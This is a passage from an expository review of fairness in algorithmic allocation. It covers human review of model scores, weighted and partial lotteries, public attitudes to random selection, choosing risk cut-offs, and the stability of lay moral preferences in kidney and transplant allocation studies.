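| All | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. Showing the second model's score seemed to raise the admission rate by 3.7 percentage points when that score was four points higher, but to lower it by 4.7 when the score was five points higher. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a better chance of getting in, the average effect was slightly negative.

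The experiment rules out a large effect, but not an increase of one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of that size would raise their chances by a quarter.

The result also does not show whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or used them while discounting small differences. If they mostly ignored the scores, the choice of model did little harm because the model had little influence. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention and never used it as a cut-off. Officers might respond differently if they were given a firm recommendation or had less time and experience.

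The experiment did not test deferral. Officers reviewed every application, including those on which the models agreed, and saw only one score, without learning when another model disagreed. The researchers also didn't have two officers judge the same file independently. With deferral, an applicant's outcome might therefore depend less on which model was used but still depend on which officer reviewed the file, as outcomes for food pantries in Pittsburgh depended on which dispatcher answered.

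Evidence from other settings on whether human review helps is mixed. In a Pennsylvania study the researchers cite, child-welfare staff decided which reports to investigate, and their judgement reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended bail terms to impose harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In a laboratory study, people checking an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

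### What people want from a human

Someone who asks for a human may want an explanation, a person who can consider unusual circumstances, or a way to appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) examined several of these wishes separately in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems. They randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it had.

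| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human look again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 points |
| An independent body checks it for bias | 6.8 points |

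People valued a human decision-maker about as much as a large cut in errors, and they valued an appeal and an explanation separately. An appeal mattered about as much to them when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%, although it should have mattered more at 30% if they wanted appeals mainly to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value procedures partly as a sign of respect, though people may also have doubted that appeals would work in a bad system.

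The job seekers had only a slight preference about what the human did. In one version, a human made every decision after seeing the AI's suggestions. In another, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose only among those who passed. People preferred the first version by just 3 points. An employer could therefore satisfy much of the stated wish for a human without anyone reading the applications the AI rejected.

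The choices were hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by choosing a safeguard. Real reviews take time, and a reviewer may repeat the score's mistake. Still, the results suggest that deferral alone would meet only some of people's wishes. A nurse who records her reasons can explain a refusal and take account of the missing bus service. But she sees only the cases on which the models disagree, and applicants can't ask for her review themselves.

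An appeal would give Farid a chance that deferral doesn't, because he could use it even though both models agreed to refuse him. The office would have to reserve time for appeals. If 5% of its 10,000 cases were in dispute, its one reviewer would have about 1,070 hours a year left, enough for some 2,100 appeals. If 40% were in dispute, those cases alone would take the reviewer more than a year.

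## Drawing lots: why theorists recommend it and survey respondents reject it

If a nurse reads both files and still can't tell whether Ben or Dev needs the home visits more, she could toss a coin. Random choice came last when Meyer and colleagues' respondents compared ways to handle models that give different results, but some philosophers and computer scientists think it is sometimes the only fair way to choose.

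### Equal claims and equal chances

The best-known argument for drawing lots comes from the philosopher John Broome. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when fairness requires a random choice and argued that adding up benefits can't answer the question. His theory starts instead from people's claims, meaning what they are owed in fairness.

Suppose Ben and Dev have equally strong claims to the last place at a clinic. If the clinic just picks Dev, it treats Ben's claim as though it had disappeared. It can't split the place, so the closest it can come to satisfying both claims is to give each man a 50% chance of getting it. Broome calls this "surrogate satisfaction", which is worth less than the place but more than nothing.

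When claims are unequal, the lottery should be weighted. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, gives the example of a donor heart to which Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's. Ann should have a two-thirds chance of getting it and Bryant one third. Broome argues that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce terrible results. If a medicine could save one person's life or another person's finger, the lottery will occasionally save the finger. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood add that nobody can calculate the right odds, because nobody knows how much more a life counts than a finger. Sharadin replies that the theory needs only the ratio between claims, and that a theory of fairness doesn't have to explain how to measure them.

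That reply may be enough to defend the theory, but the clinic would still have to score patients' need, and a lottery requires better scores than a ranking does because the odds depend on the ratio between scores. Ana's need score is 9 and Elif's is 3, so Ana would get three tickets for each of Elif's. If the clinic had used a scale from 10 to 20, their scores would be 19 and 13. Ana would still rank first, but she would get fewer than one and a half tickets for each of Elif's.

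Broome thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. According to a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, people with equal claims "have been treated with perfect fairness" if they all get the same amount, however small. Throwing away a kidney that two patients both need would therefore be fair to them, though obviously wrong. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

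Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that the case for lotteries applies in fewer situations than its supporters think, and that officials should usually give scarce life-saving resources directly to the people with the strongest claims. The force of this argument depends largely on how often officials can tell who those people are.

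### The same rejection everywhere

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that officials who rely on predictions often can't tell whose claim is strongest. The records may leave out what matters, and a person unlike anyone in the training data may get a score that means very little. Always choosing the top scorers treats these estimates as more certain than they are.

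Their other argument, about many decisions taken together, builds on Creel and Hellman's view that arbitrary rules become a moral problem when they shut a person out everywhere. On this view, a single employer with an arbitrary rule serves its own aims badly, but it has no general duty to applicants to serve them well. Shutting someone out of a whole area of life, however, needs a justification. An arbitrary rule provides none, and even a sensible rule may not provide a strong enough one.

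This could plausibly happen in hiring. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite a 2023 report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States, used hiring software from the same supplier, HireVue. Companies that adapt the software to their own needs may still reject many of the same people. Companies that build their own models may do so too, because developers who follow the same conventions tend to produce models that behave alike, as Ganesh and colleagues point out.

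One rejection can also make the next more likely. Someone who gets good medical care today may have a better prognosis next year, and so a higher place in the next queue. A lottery can interrupt this pattern by sometimes giving an early chance to a person with a slightly lower score.

### Five applicants and two interviews

In this invented example, an employer can interview two of five applicants. A model estimates each person's chance of being qualified, and the employer treats that estimate as the strength of their claim. Under the weighted lottery that Jain, Creel and Wilson describe, the employer draws one name at a time, and in each round

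chance of being drawn = own score / sum of the scores still in the draw

The five scores add up to 2.5, so Kemi's score of 0.2 gives her an 8% chance of winning the first round. If Gita wins that round, the remaining scores add up to 1.7 and Kemi's chance in the second round is about 12%. Across all possible orders, Kemi has an 18% chance of an interview.

In answer to Hooker, Jain, Creel and Wilson also propose a partial lottery. The employer gives some places to the top scorers and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. In the example, Gita gets the first interview, and Hugo and Ines enter a weighted draw for the second.

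| Applicant | Score | Chance under a strict cut-off | Chance in a full weighted lottery | Chance in a partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.80 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Hugo | 0.60 | 100% | 48% | 52% |
| Ines | 0.55 | 0% | 45% | 48% |
| Jonas | 0.35 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Kemi | 0.20 | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Suppose the same five people apply to ten employers that all use this model and each have two interviews to offer. Each employer that uses a lottery holds its own draw.

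| | Strict cut-off | Full lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people each employer can expect among its two interviews | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.38 |
| Applicants expected to get no interview anywhere | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Qualified people expected to get at least one interview | 1.40 | 2.46 | 1.95 |

The strict cut-off is best for each employer, but together the ten employers use 20 interviews to meet the same two people. With full lotteries they would probably meet everyone, including nearly all of the 2.5 qualified people expected from the scores. An employer considering only its own interviews has no reason to accept the lower figure in the first row, so the full lottery might need a rule or an agreement. The partial lottery lowers each employer's figure by almost nothing and gives Ines an excellent chance of an interview somewhere, but it does not help Jonas or Kemi.

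The draws must be separate, because if HireVue or another supplier held one draw and sent the result to all ten employers, three people would again be shut out everywhere.

The employer could also use the model's uncertainty to set the odds. Suppose it trains ten models. All ten rank Gita in the top two, but six rank Hugo there with her and four rank Ines. Gita would get an interview, and a draw would decide the other, with a 60% chance for Hugo and 40% for Ines. This version would suit the clinic, because the clinic holds a draw only where its models disagree.

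### Gains and costs in real records

Jain, Creel and Wilson tested these methods on Swiss records from 2003. They imagined an agency that could give job-search help to a quarter of the unemployed and wanted to reach people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When the agency chose the people with the highest scores from a random forest, 64.3% of them were in that group. When it drew lots for a third of the places according to how often 11 retrained models had picked each person, the figure was 64.1%. When it instead drew lots for a third of the places among the people closest to the cut-off, the figure was 63.7%.

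Swapping people near a cut-off makes so little difference because they have nearly equal chances of being the right choice. But the test measured only whether the help reached people who would have stayed unemployed, not whether it would have got them a job.

The researchers also simulated several decision-makers who share slightly noisy scores. In one typical setting with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered the expected benefit by 2% and cut by more than 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

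Jain and colleagues got more modest results in 2025 when they tried a partial lottery on the American hospital data. They gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and drew lots for the rest among the patients with the next-highest scores. When there were places for a quarter of the patients, the share of places going to qualified people fell from about 87.5% to 86.9%. When there were places for half the patients and more of them were qualified, it fell from about 90.4% to 88.5%.

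In return, the hospital could choose a slightly wider range of people. In the first of these settings, two lottery draws gave a patient the same result 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 99% for two equally good models. Two selections drawn from all the equally good selections would have agreed only 80% of the time. Jain and colleagues write that the lottery beat every method of generating alternative models on all their fairness measures, but their figures support this in only three of the four settings they tabulate.

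A lottery near the cut-off can't correct a mistake that every model makes. Both of the clinic's models rank Farid too low, so he would not be in the draw. To include him, the clinic would have to hold a much wider lottery and give more places to people who don't need them.

Randomising can also help when places aren't limited, as in lending. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, replaced the strict cut-off with a curve:

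P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(score − γ)))

Here γ is the score at which an applicant has a 50% chance of a loan, and β sets how steep the curve is. With γ at 0.5 and β at 10, an applicant who scores 0.6 has a 73% chance and one who scores 0.4 has a 27% chance. As β grows, the curve approaches a strict cut-off.

Drawing lots between two cut-offs can help because it averages their results. Suppose one cut-off earns a bank 100 and leaves a gap of 10 between the average benefits of two groups, while another earns 60 and leaves no gap. A cut-off in between might earn 75 with a gap of 8. Tossing a coin between the first two for each applicant would earn 80 on average with a gap of 5, which is better than the in-between cut-off on both counts.

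Gupta and colleagues found that random policies help only under certain conditions. When the aim was to equalise benefits between groups and every group faced the same rule, random policies clearly widened the choice of trade-offs on three of five datasets. They helped only slightly on German credit records and not at all on hospital records of sepsis. When the aim was to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, they added almost nothing on any dataset. The gains are group averages, so two applicants with identical scores can still get opposite decisions.

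Randomness is inappropriate in some decisions, even when its drawbacks are small. Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not in competition with other defendants.

### How people rate lotteries

Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people in Switzerland, including doctors and medical students, to rate the fairness of different ways to allocate 100 kidneys among 500 patients, hospital beds in a flu epidemic, and hip replacements. For kidneys, 84% of laypeople thought it fair to put the sickest first, and 70% thought it fair to go by the waiting list. In all three cases, laypeople and general practitioners rated two methods as very unfair: holding a lottery and favouring people who paid towards their treatment.

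*Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, carried out during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 15,380 respondents, from 14 countries, read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. Half read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and pick those who would benefit most. Each person rated only the method they had read about, from 0 (strongly disagree that it is appropriate) to 100 (strongly agree).

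| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |
| All 14 countries | 37 | 61 |

The committee was rated higher than the lottery in every country, though in India the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of the lottery varied far more than ratings of the committee, and Indians rated the lottery higher than the French or Chileans rated the experts, so dislike of lotteries is not universal.

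Politics doesn't consistently explain attitudes to lotteries either. In the 14 countries, people on the right rated the lottery at 50 on average and people on the left at 28, but in Switzerland people on the left were more likely to call a lottery fair. Thomas and colleagues write that people with higher incomes were keener on lotteries, but their figures show the opposite, with averages of 36 for high earners and 43 for low earners.

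### Possible reasons for the dislike

People may reject a lottery because they think somebody could find a better answer. Both surveys encouraged this belief. The Swiss respondents knew that some patients were sicker than others, which a plain lottery ignores. Respondents to the vaccine survey were told that doctors would look for the nurses who would benefit most, but not that the doctors might be unable to tell. Thomas and colleagues accept that the gap might have been smaller if people had known how hard such judgements are.

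But this can't be the whole explanation. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch students had to choose between two patients who would both die without the only free bed. Most students said the two were equally deserving, yet only 17% used a coin to decide, and 36% thought a coin toss was fair. The American respondents who could choose a coin flip between kidney patients did so more often, in about 30% of their answers, so reluctance to pick at random varies even in matters of life and death.

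Another possibility is that people want a reason for the result. The popularity of waiting lists supports this. A patient's registration date reveals little about how ill they are, and critics say that queues favour well-off people, who tend to register sooner. But a queue lets the hospital tell a patient that somebody else had waited longer, a reason it can't give after a draw. People may also feel that waiting longer gives a patient a stronger claim to a place, which a lottery ignores.

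High stakes explain less of the opposition to lotteries than one might expect. The Swiss laypeople gave very similar answers about hips and kidneys, even though a patient can live with a bad hip and may die without a kidney. None of the cases was trivial, however, so people might still accept a lottery for something like a seat upgrade.

The surveys' wording may matter too. The vaccine survey described the doctors as expert, independent and unconnected with the nurses, but mentioned no advantage of the lottery, such as that bribes or pressure could not affect the draw. The word "lottery" may also remind people of gambling. Neither survey tested a different description, so it is not known how much of the gap comes from the wording.

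More importantly, respondents in these surveys judged a plain draw among everybody who wanted the good, whereas Jain, Creel and Wilson recommend a draw for the last few places among people whom the evidence can't separate. The closest option in the Swiss survey combined youth, prognosis and drawing lots. Laypeople rated it neither fair nor unfair, while 73% of general practitioners considered it fair for kidneys. Because the option also favoured the young, the ratings don't show what either group thought of the lottery part.

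### Where organisations already draw lots

Lotteries are more common than these ratings suggest. Thomas and colleagues list American hunting permits, military drafts, secondary school places in England and medical school places in the Netherlands as examples. Oregon once used a lottery to decide who could join its public health insurance programme. In a report on COVID-19 vaccines, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended setting priority groups first and choosing at random within a group if there weren't enough doses.

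Lotteries can be unpopular even where they are used. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) notes the public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, began to allocate school places by lottery. Saunders defends lotteries between people with equal claims because, unlike auctions, they keep out unjust influences.

A weighted lottery has also worked on a large scale. During the pandemic, a 35-hospital system in the eastern United States used one to offer a scarce antibody treatment to more than 10,000 people, with better odds for those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* reports that the weighting directed more of the drug to Black patients than an unweighted draw would have. But Black patients who won were less likely than other winners to receive the treatment. An organiser who wants fair results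 therefore has to set the odds and also find out why some winners are not treated.

Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025) point out in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* that organisers must also decide who may enter and what happens to the losers. The clinic could give Ben better odds in the next draw, but that would give him priority over new applicants who may be just as ill.

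### Unpopular or unfair

Krütli and colleagues acknowledge that ethicists may refuse to derive what is right from survey results, but argue that rules in a democracy won't last unless a majority supports them. That argument concerns legitimacy and doesn't show that lotteries are unfair. If Ben and Dev have equal claims, their claims remain equal even if most people in a poll dislike coin tosses.

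Popular opinion can still count against a particular lottery. If people object because the draw ignores illness or years of waiting, they may have noticed a claim that the organiser left out. The organiser should then change the odds or limit the draw to people who are equal in that respect. Opinion may also matter to Broome's argument that a chance is a partial substitute for the good. If the losers see no value in having had a chance, it is harder to argue that the draw gave them anything, although Broome could answer that it respected their claims whether or not they felt better for it.

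Approval in a survey is also a poor guide to how losers will behave. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of people who were told that they had been passed over for a vaccine and were later offered one. They were 22% more likely to refuse it if they had lost a lottery than if they didn't know how recipients had been chosen. Refusals were even more common when priority had gone to people in areas with more infections or to high-risk people living with their families, so a reason that sounds better than chance can evidently cause more resentment.

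The clinic can't avoid chance by refusing to hold a lottery. If an analyst keeps one of two equally good models because of a random seed, chance has already decided between Ben and Dev, and the model will keep favouring the same kinds of patient for as long as the clinic uses it. Saunders argues that a deliberate lottery can be better than a "natural" one that may be biased. A public draw would at least let the clinic tell Ben truthfully that it couldn't distinguish his need from Dev's and that both had the same chance of the place.

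## How well lay answers can guide a technical choice

A patient at the clinic could oppose a lottery for the last place because she dislikes leaving it to chance, which is a value that data can't prove mistaken. She could also oppose it because she expects a lottery to send many more visits to people who don't need them. That forecast is probably wrong, since the partial lottery that Jain and colleagues simulated wasted only slightly more places. A survey that asks only whether she approves of lotteries can't distinguish between the two objections.

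Designers who consult the public often mix three kinds of question. Value questions are about what matters and how much. Factual questions are about what would happen under each option. Technical questions are about which method best achieves an aim already chosen. Setting the cut-off of a risk score involves all three.

### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose the clinic can afford to visit every patient it thinks worth visiting, and has to decide what level of risk qualifies a patient for a visit. It has 1,000 patients. The model estimates that 100 of them have a 50% risk of an emergency admission, 200 have a 25% risk, 300 have a 10% risk and 400 have a 5% risk. If these estimates are right, 150 patients will need an emergency admission. A visit is needless if the patient would have stayed out of hospital anyway.

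| Cut-off | Patients visited | Visits to patients who need one | Needless visits | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 300 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 8% | 600 | 130 | 470 | 20 |
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off from 40% to 20% reaches 50 more patients who need a visit and adds 150 needless visits, or three for each extra patient reached. Lowering it again to 8% adds nine needless visits for each extra patient reached, and visiting everybody adds 19.

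Suppose that missing one patient is as bad as making k needless visits. If a patient's risk is p, a visit to them has a 1 − p chance of being needless. Leaving them out has a chance p of doing k times as much harm. The visit is worthwhile if

k × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 5, the clinic should visit everyone whose risk is above about 17%, which here means the 300 patients at 25% or 50%.

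A patient needs no training to help set k. She knows what it is like to wait at home for a nurse she didn't need, and she may know what it is like to arrive at hospital in an ambulance. But she can't work out the consequences of her answer without help. If she says 20, the clinic visits all 1,000 patients, 850 of them needlessly, and she may want to reconsider when she sees the table.

The analyst has to check whether the risk estimates are right. If 20% of the patients with an estimated risk of 10% actually went to hospital, visiting them would add four needless visits for each patient reached instead of nine, and a clinic with k = 5 should include them. People can't detect such an error by thinking about values, but a patient might know where to look for it, for instance among people who miss appointments because the bus doesn't run.

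The division isn't perfect, because whoever prepares the table also decides which consequences to show. This table doesn't show which neighbourhoods the missed patients live in.

### Asking about outcomes

Many studies of organ allocation ask people to choose between two patients and build a rule from the answers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses means with ends. In their view, people should say what they want the whole system to achieve, and a computer should find the rule that achieves it.

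In a study of heart transplants, people compared pairs of hypothetical results for the whole transplant system. The results differed in features such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, ease of transport and equity. Software chose each pair so that the answer would rule out many of the weights the person might still give these features, and it needed about 40 comparisons per person. The researchers then combined people's weights and searched for the policy that scored best on them. By this measure, the current American policy achieved 66% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have achieved, and the new policy achieved 95%. These figures measure how closely each policy matches what the participants asked for, not whether they asked for the right things.

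The results that people compared did not have to be achievable, so the weights can still be used if the supply of hearts changes. By contrast, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, showed people only results that a real policy could produce. They created 25 rules for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, based on patients' ages and waiting times, and simulated each rule with British data from April to July 2020. For each rule, people saw the number of life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the chances of surviving and of getting a bed.

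The researchers tested whether questions tailored to a person's earlier answers reveal more than random ones. Each of 193 online workers answered ten tailored comparisons, chosen by software, and ten random ones. The software recommended a policy based on each set of answers, and the workers then compared the two policies. The policy based on tailored questions was preferred by 94 people and the other by 61, while 38 were indifferent. Tailoring the questions therefore helped, but about two in five of those with a preference favoured the policy based on random questions.

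Participants may not have taken in everything they saw. Each comparison contained 28 figures, and the average person finished all 21 comparisons and three short puzzles in six and a half minutes, or less than 20 seconds per comparison. Both sets of questions were about outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about outcomes works better than asking people to choose between patients.

Some values don't concern outcomes. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Some wanted to hold past drinking or crimes against a patient, whatever the effect on the transplant. Others thought it unfair to count obesity against a patient who couldn't have avoided it. Most of the people who wrote their own tests for a credit model likewise made a rule about what information the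 model could use. A designer who asks only about results for the whole system will miss such views. To include them, the designer would have to limit which policies the computer may consider.

### Whether people understand a fairness rule

Some consultations ask people to judge a technical measure directly. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people understand such measures. In the first of two online surveys, 147 Americans read about demographic parity, presented as a rule for a manager giving out jobs or awards. They answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). The average score was 6.2 out of 9.

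The second survey randomly gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules, this time with pictures. One rule was demographic parity, another required equal shares of unqualified men and women to get offers, and a third required equal shares of qualified men and women to be turned down. The fourth, equalised odds, required both of these equal shares. Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that turned out to measure understanding poorly, and people answered an average of 53% of the rest correctly. That is low, since seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers and people could often have guessed correctly.

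People with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished secondary school. The rule about rejecting qualified applicants was the hardest, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity. Several people couldn't see why an employer would turn down a qualified person at all. The wording may have caused some of this trouble. Every qualified applicant either gets an offer or doesn't, so the same rule could instead say that equal shares of qualified men and women must get offers.

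People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 on comprehension, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The pattern was the same in the second survey, but the correlation was only −0.11, too weak to predict any one person's opinion. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see what it sacrifices. They worry that people with the poorest understanding of an unfair system may also be the least likely to protest against it.

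Designers can't reliably tell whether people understand a rule by asking them. In the first survey, confident people scored higher, but in the second, confidence and scores were unrelated. Many people were also judging something other than the rule. In the first survey, 57 of the 146 people who answered a question about this said they had relied wholly or partly on their own idea of the right decision, and they scored much lower than the rest. Poor understanding might also help explain why fairness ratings hardly changed when people learned that a second model was equally good.

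Better teaching can probably help. The people whom Luo and colleagues taught individually scored much higher on a quiz. But their quiz was different, they recruited through a university, and they had no untaught group for comparison, so we can't tell from the gap how much the teaching helped.

More explanation can also backfire, as it did in the "trust junk" study. Designers should therefore test whether people can use an explanation to predict what a rule will do, not just whether they find it helpful.

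### The same question on another day

People can understand a question and still answer it differently a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people, who answered 60 comparisons per session. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

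Three of the six comparisons were easy, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The others were hard. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. In this comparison, 53% of answers favoured A. On the hard comparisons, people gave their usual answer between 86% and 88% of the time. Somebody who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59%, because one side nearly always comes up more often than the other. So people had real leanings, but only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

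People were more likely to switch when their own weights gave the two patients similar totals, and this closeness was the best predictor of switching. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the hard comparisons, they also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, typically eight seconds instead of six.

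Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. Two models of the same person, from different days, agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. In the same test, models of an artificial respondent that always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%. About half of the disagreement between a person's models therefore comes from trying to learn a rule from 60 answers or fewer, and would appear even if people were perfectly consistent.

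*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar wavering in a larger study, which followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants' answers to repeated comparisons changed about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. For 153 people, both the answers and the weights that models learned from those answers were unstable. Models of these people were wrong 16 percentage points more often than models of the 147 steadiest people, and mostly became less accurate over time. The general public may waver more than these figures suggest, because over 800 other people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions.

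Some participants relied more and more on whichever feature they thought most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers, or working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

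### How a wavering answer becomes a fixed weight

An allocation rule needs one number, even if the person behind it gave several. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model in a form that includes the weights:

log(chance of A / chance of B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

Suppose Nadia keeps seeing the same two patients. A would gain 10 more years of life than B, but B has waited 4 years longer. Her other answers have fixed her weight on a year of life at 0.2, and the computer has to find w, her weight on a year of waiting:

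log(chance of A / chance of B) = 10 × 0.2 − 4w

| When Nadia answered | Times she chose A | w | One year of waiting counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7 of 10 | 0.29 | 1.4 years of life |
| Thursday | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 years of life |
| Both days together | 12 of 20 | 0.40 | 2.0 years of life |

Changing two of the ten answers nearly doubled the weight given to waiting. Suppose Carlos would gain 10 more years of life than Dora from a kidney, and Dora has waited 6 years longer. With Monday's weight, Dora's extra wait counts as 8.6 years of life, so Carlos gets the kidney. With Thursday's weight it counts as 15 years, and with the combined weight 12, so Dora gets the kidney in both cases.

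The fixed weight also does not reflect how unsure Nadia was. She chose B in 8 of her 20 answers to the original comparison, but a rule with the combined weight will choose A every time. Boerstler and colleagues accept that someone who wavers between two patients may be indifferent, but the outcome still matters to the patients, and B will lose every such case.

Asking more people reduces the effect of random wavering on the result. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A and answers once, A's share among 100 people will usually be between 50% and 70%. Among 1,000 people, it will usually be between 57% and 63%. But a larger sample doesn't help if something shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, as the forecasts apparently did in the study of homeless households.

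Methods that select the most informative comparisons tend to ask people about close calls, where their answers waver most. A comparison is informative when the different weights a person might hold would lead to different answers. The methods of Johnston and colleagues and of Zilberstein and colleagues both allow for some wrong answers, but researchers can't use that allowance to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind.

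### Reasoning that a weighted sum leaves out

A person can also be consistent and still not fit the model. In the kidney interviews, ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a steady weight can't express. Some cared whether a patient had children but not how many. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences, or counted children only if the patient was young.

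Suppose one of these people thinks that having children is worth four extra years of life, whether the patient has one child or two. The straight line that best fits the values 0, 4 and 4 rises by two years per child. The model will then make mistakes in both directions:

| Choice | What the person prefers | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One child, or no children and 3 more years of life | The parent (4 beats 3) | The other patient (3 beats 2) |
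| Two children, or one child and 1 more year of life | The patient with one child (the second child adds nothing) | The patient with two children (2 beats 1) |

Asking people to state their weights doesn't solve the problem. Many interviewees said that adding up weighted features best described how they decided, but they could say only which features counted more, not by how much. One said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then found herself using it as a sign of quality of life.

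*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learn how each person treats each feature before adding the features up. A model might learn that someone ignores a feature, applies a threshold to it, or cares less about each additional unit. On kidney allocation choices, these models predicted people's answers at least as well as earlier models did, and a person can read the learned rule and object to it.

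More complicated models don't always predict better, however. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models both people's answers and their written explanations, and none predicted choices more accurately than a simple weighted sum. They also prove that, without a simplifying assumption about people's preferences, the number of questions needed to learn them can grow exponentially with the number of goals. A weighted sum is therefore often a reasonable summary of what people choose, but it is a much less reliable account of why, and it can fail badly for a patient whose case depends on a threshold.

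### Whether experts would do better

None of this gives experts a better claim to answer the value questions. They disagree about values too, as the food-rescue employees in Pittsburgh did. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues cite interviews in which kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers, which suggests that these specialists claimed authority over only part of the decision.

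Experts probably also waver on close calls, but the studies that repeated kidney questions tested only members of the public. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors and patients might waver more or less than their participants did, or for different reasons. Until somebody gives doctors the same comparisons twice, a designer has no good reason to assume that their answers are steadier. If doctors proved just as unsteady, that would be a reason to test both groups in more than one session.

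There is only thin evidence for another defence of lay answers, that people do better with time, discussion and examples. Four of the 20 kidney interviewees changed their minds while explaining their reasons, so talking affects what people say. But nobody checked a few weeks later whether the new opinions had lasted, and an interviewer can talk people into a view they wouldn't otherwise hold.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing judgements. Repeating the questions shows which answers are unstable, but it doesn't necessarily improve them. Some people in the larger kidney study seemed to simplify their reasoning as the sessions went on.

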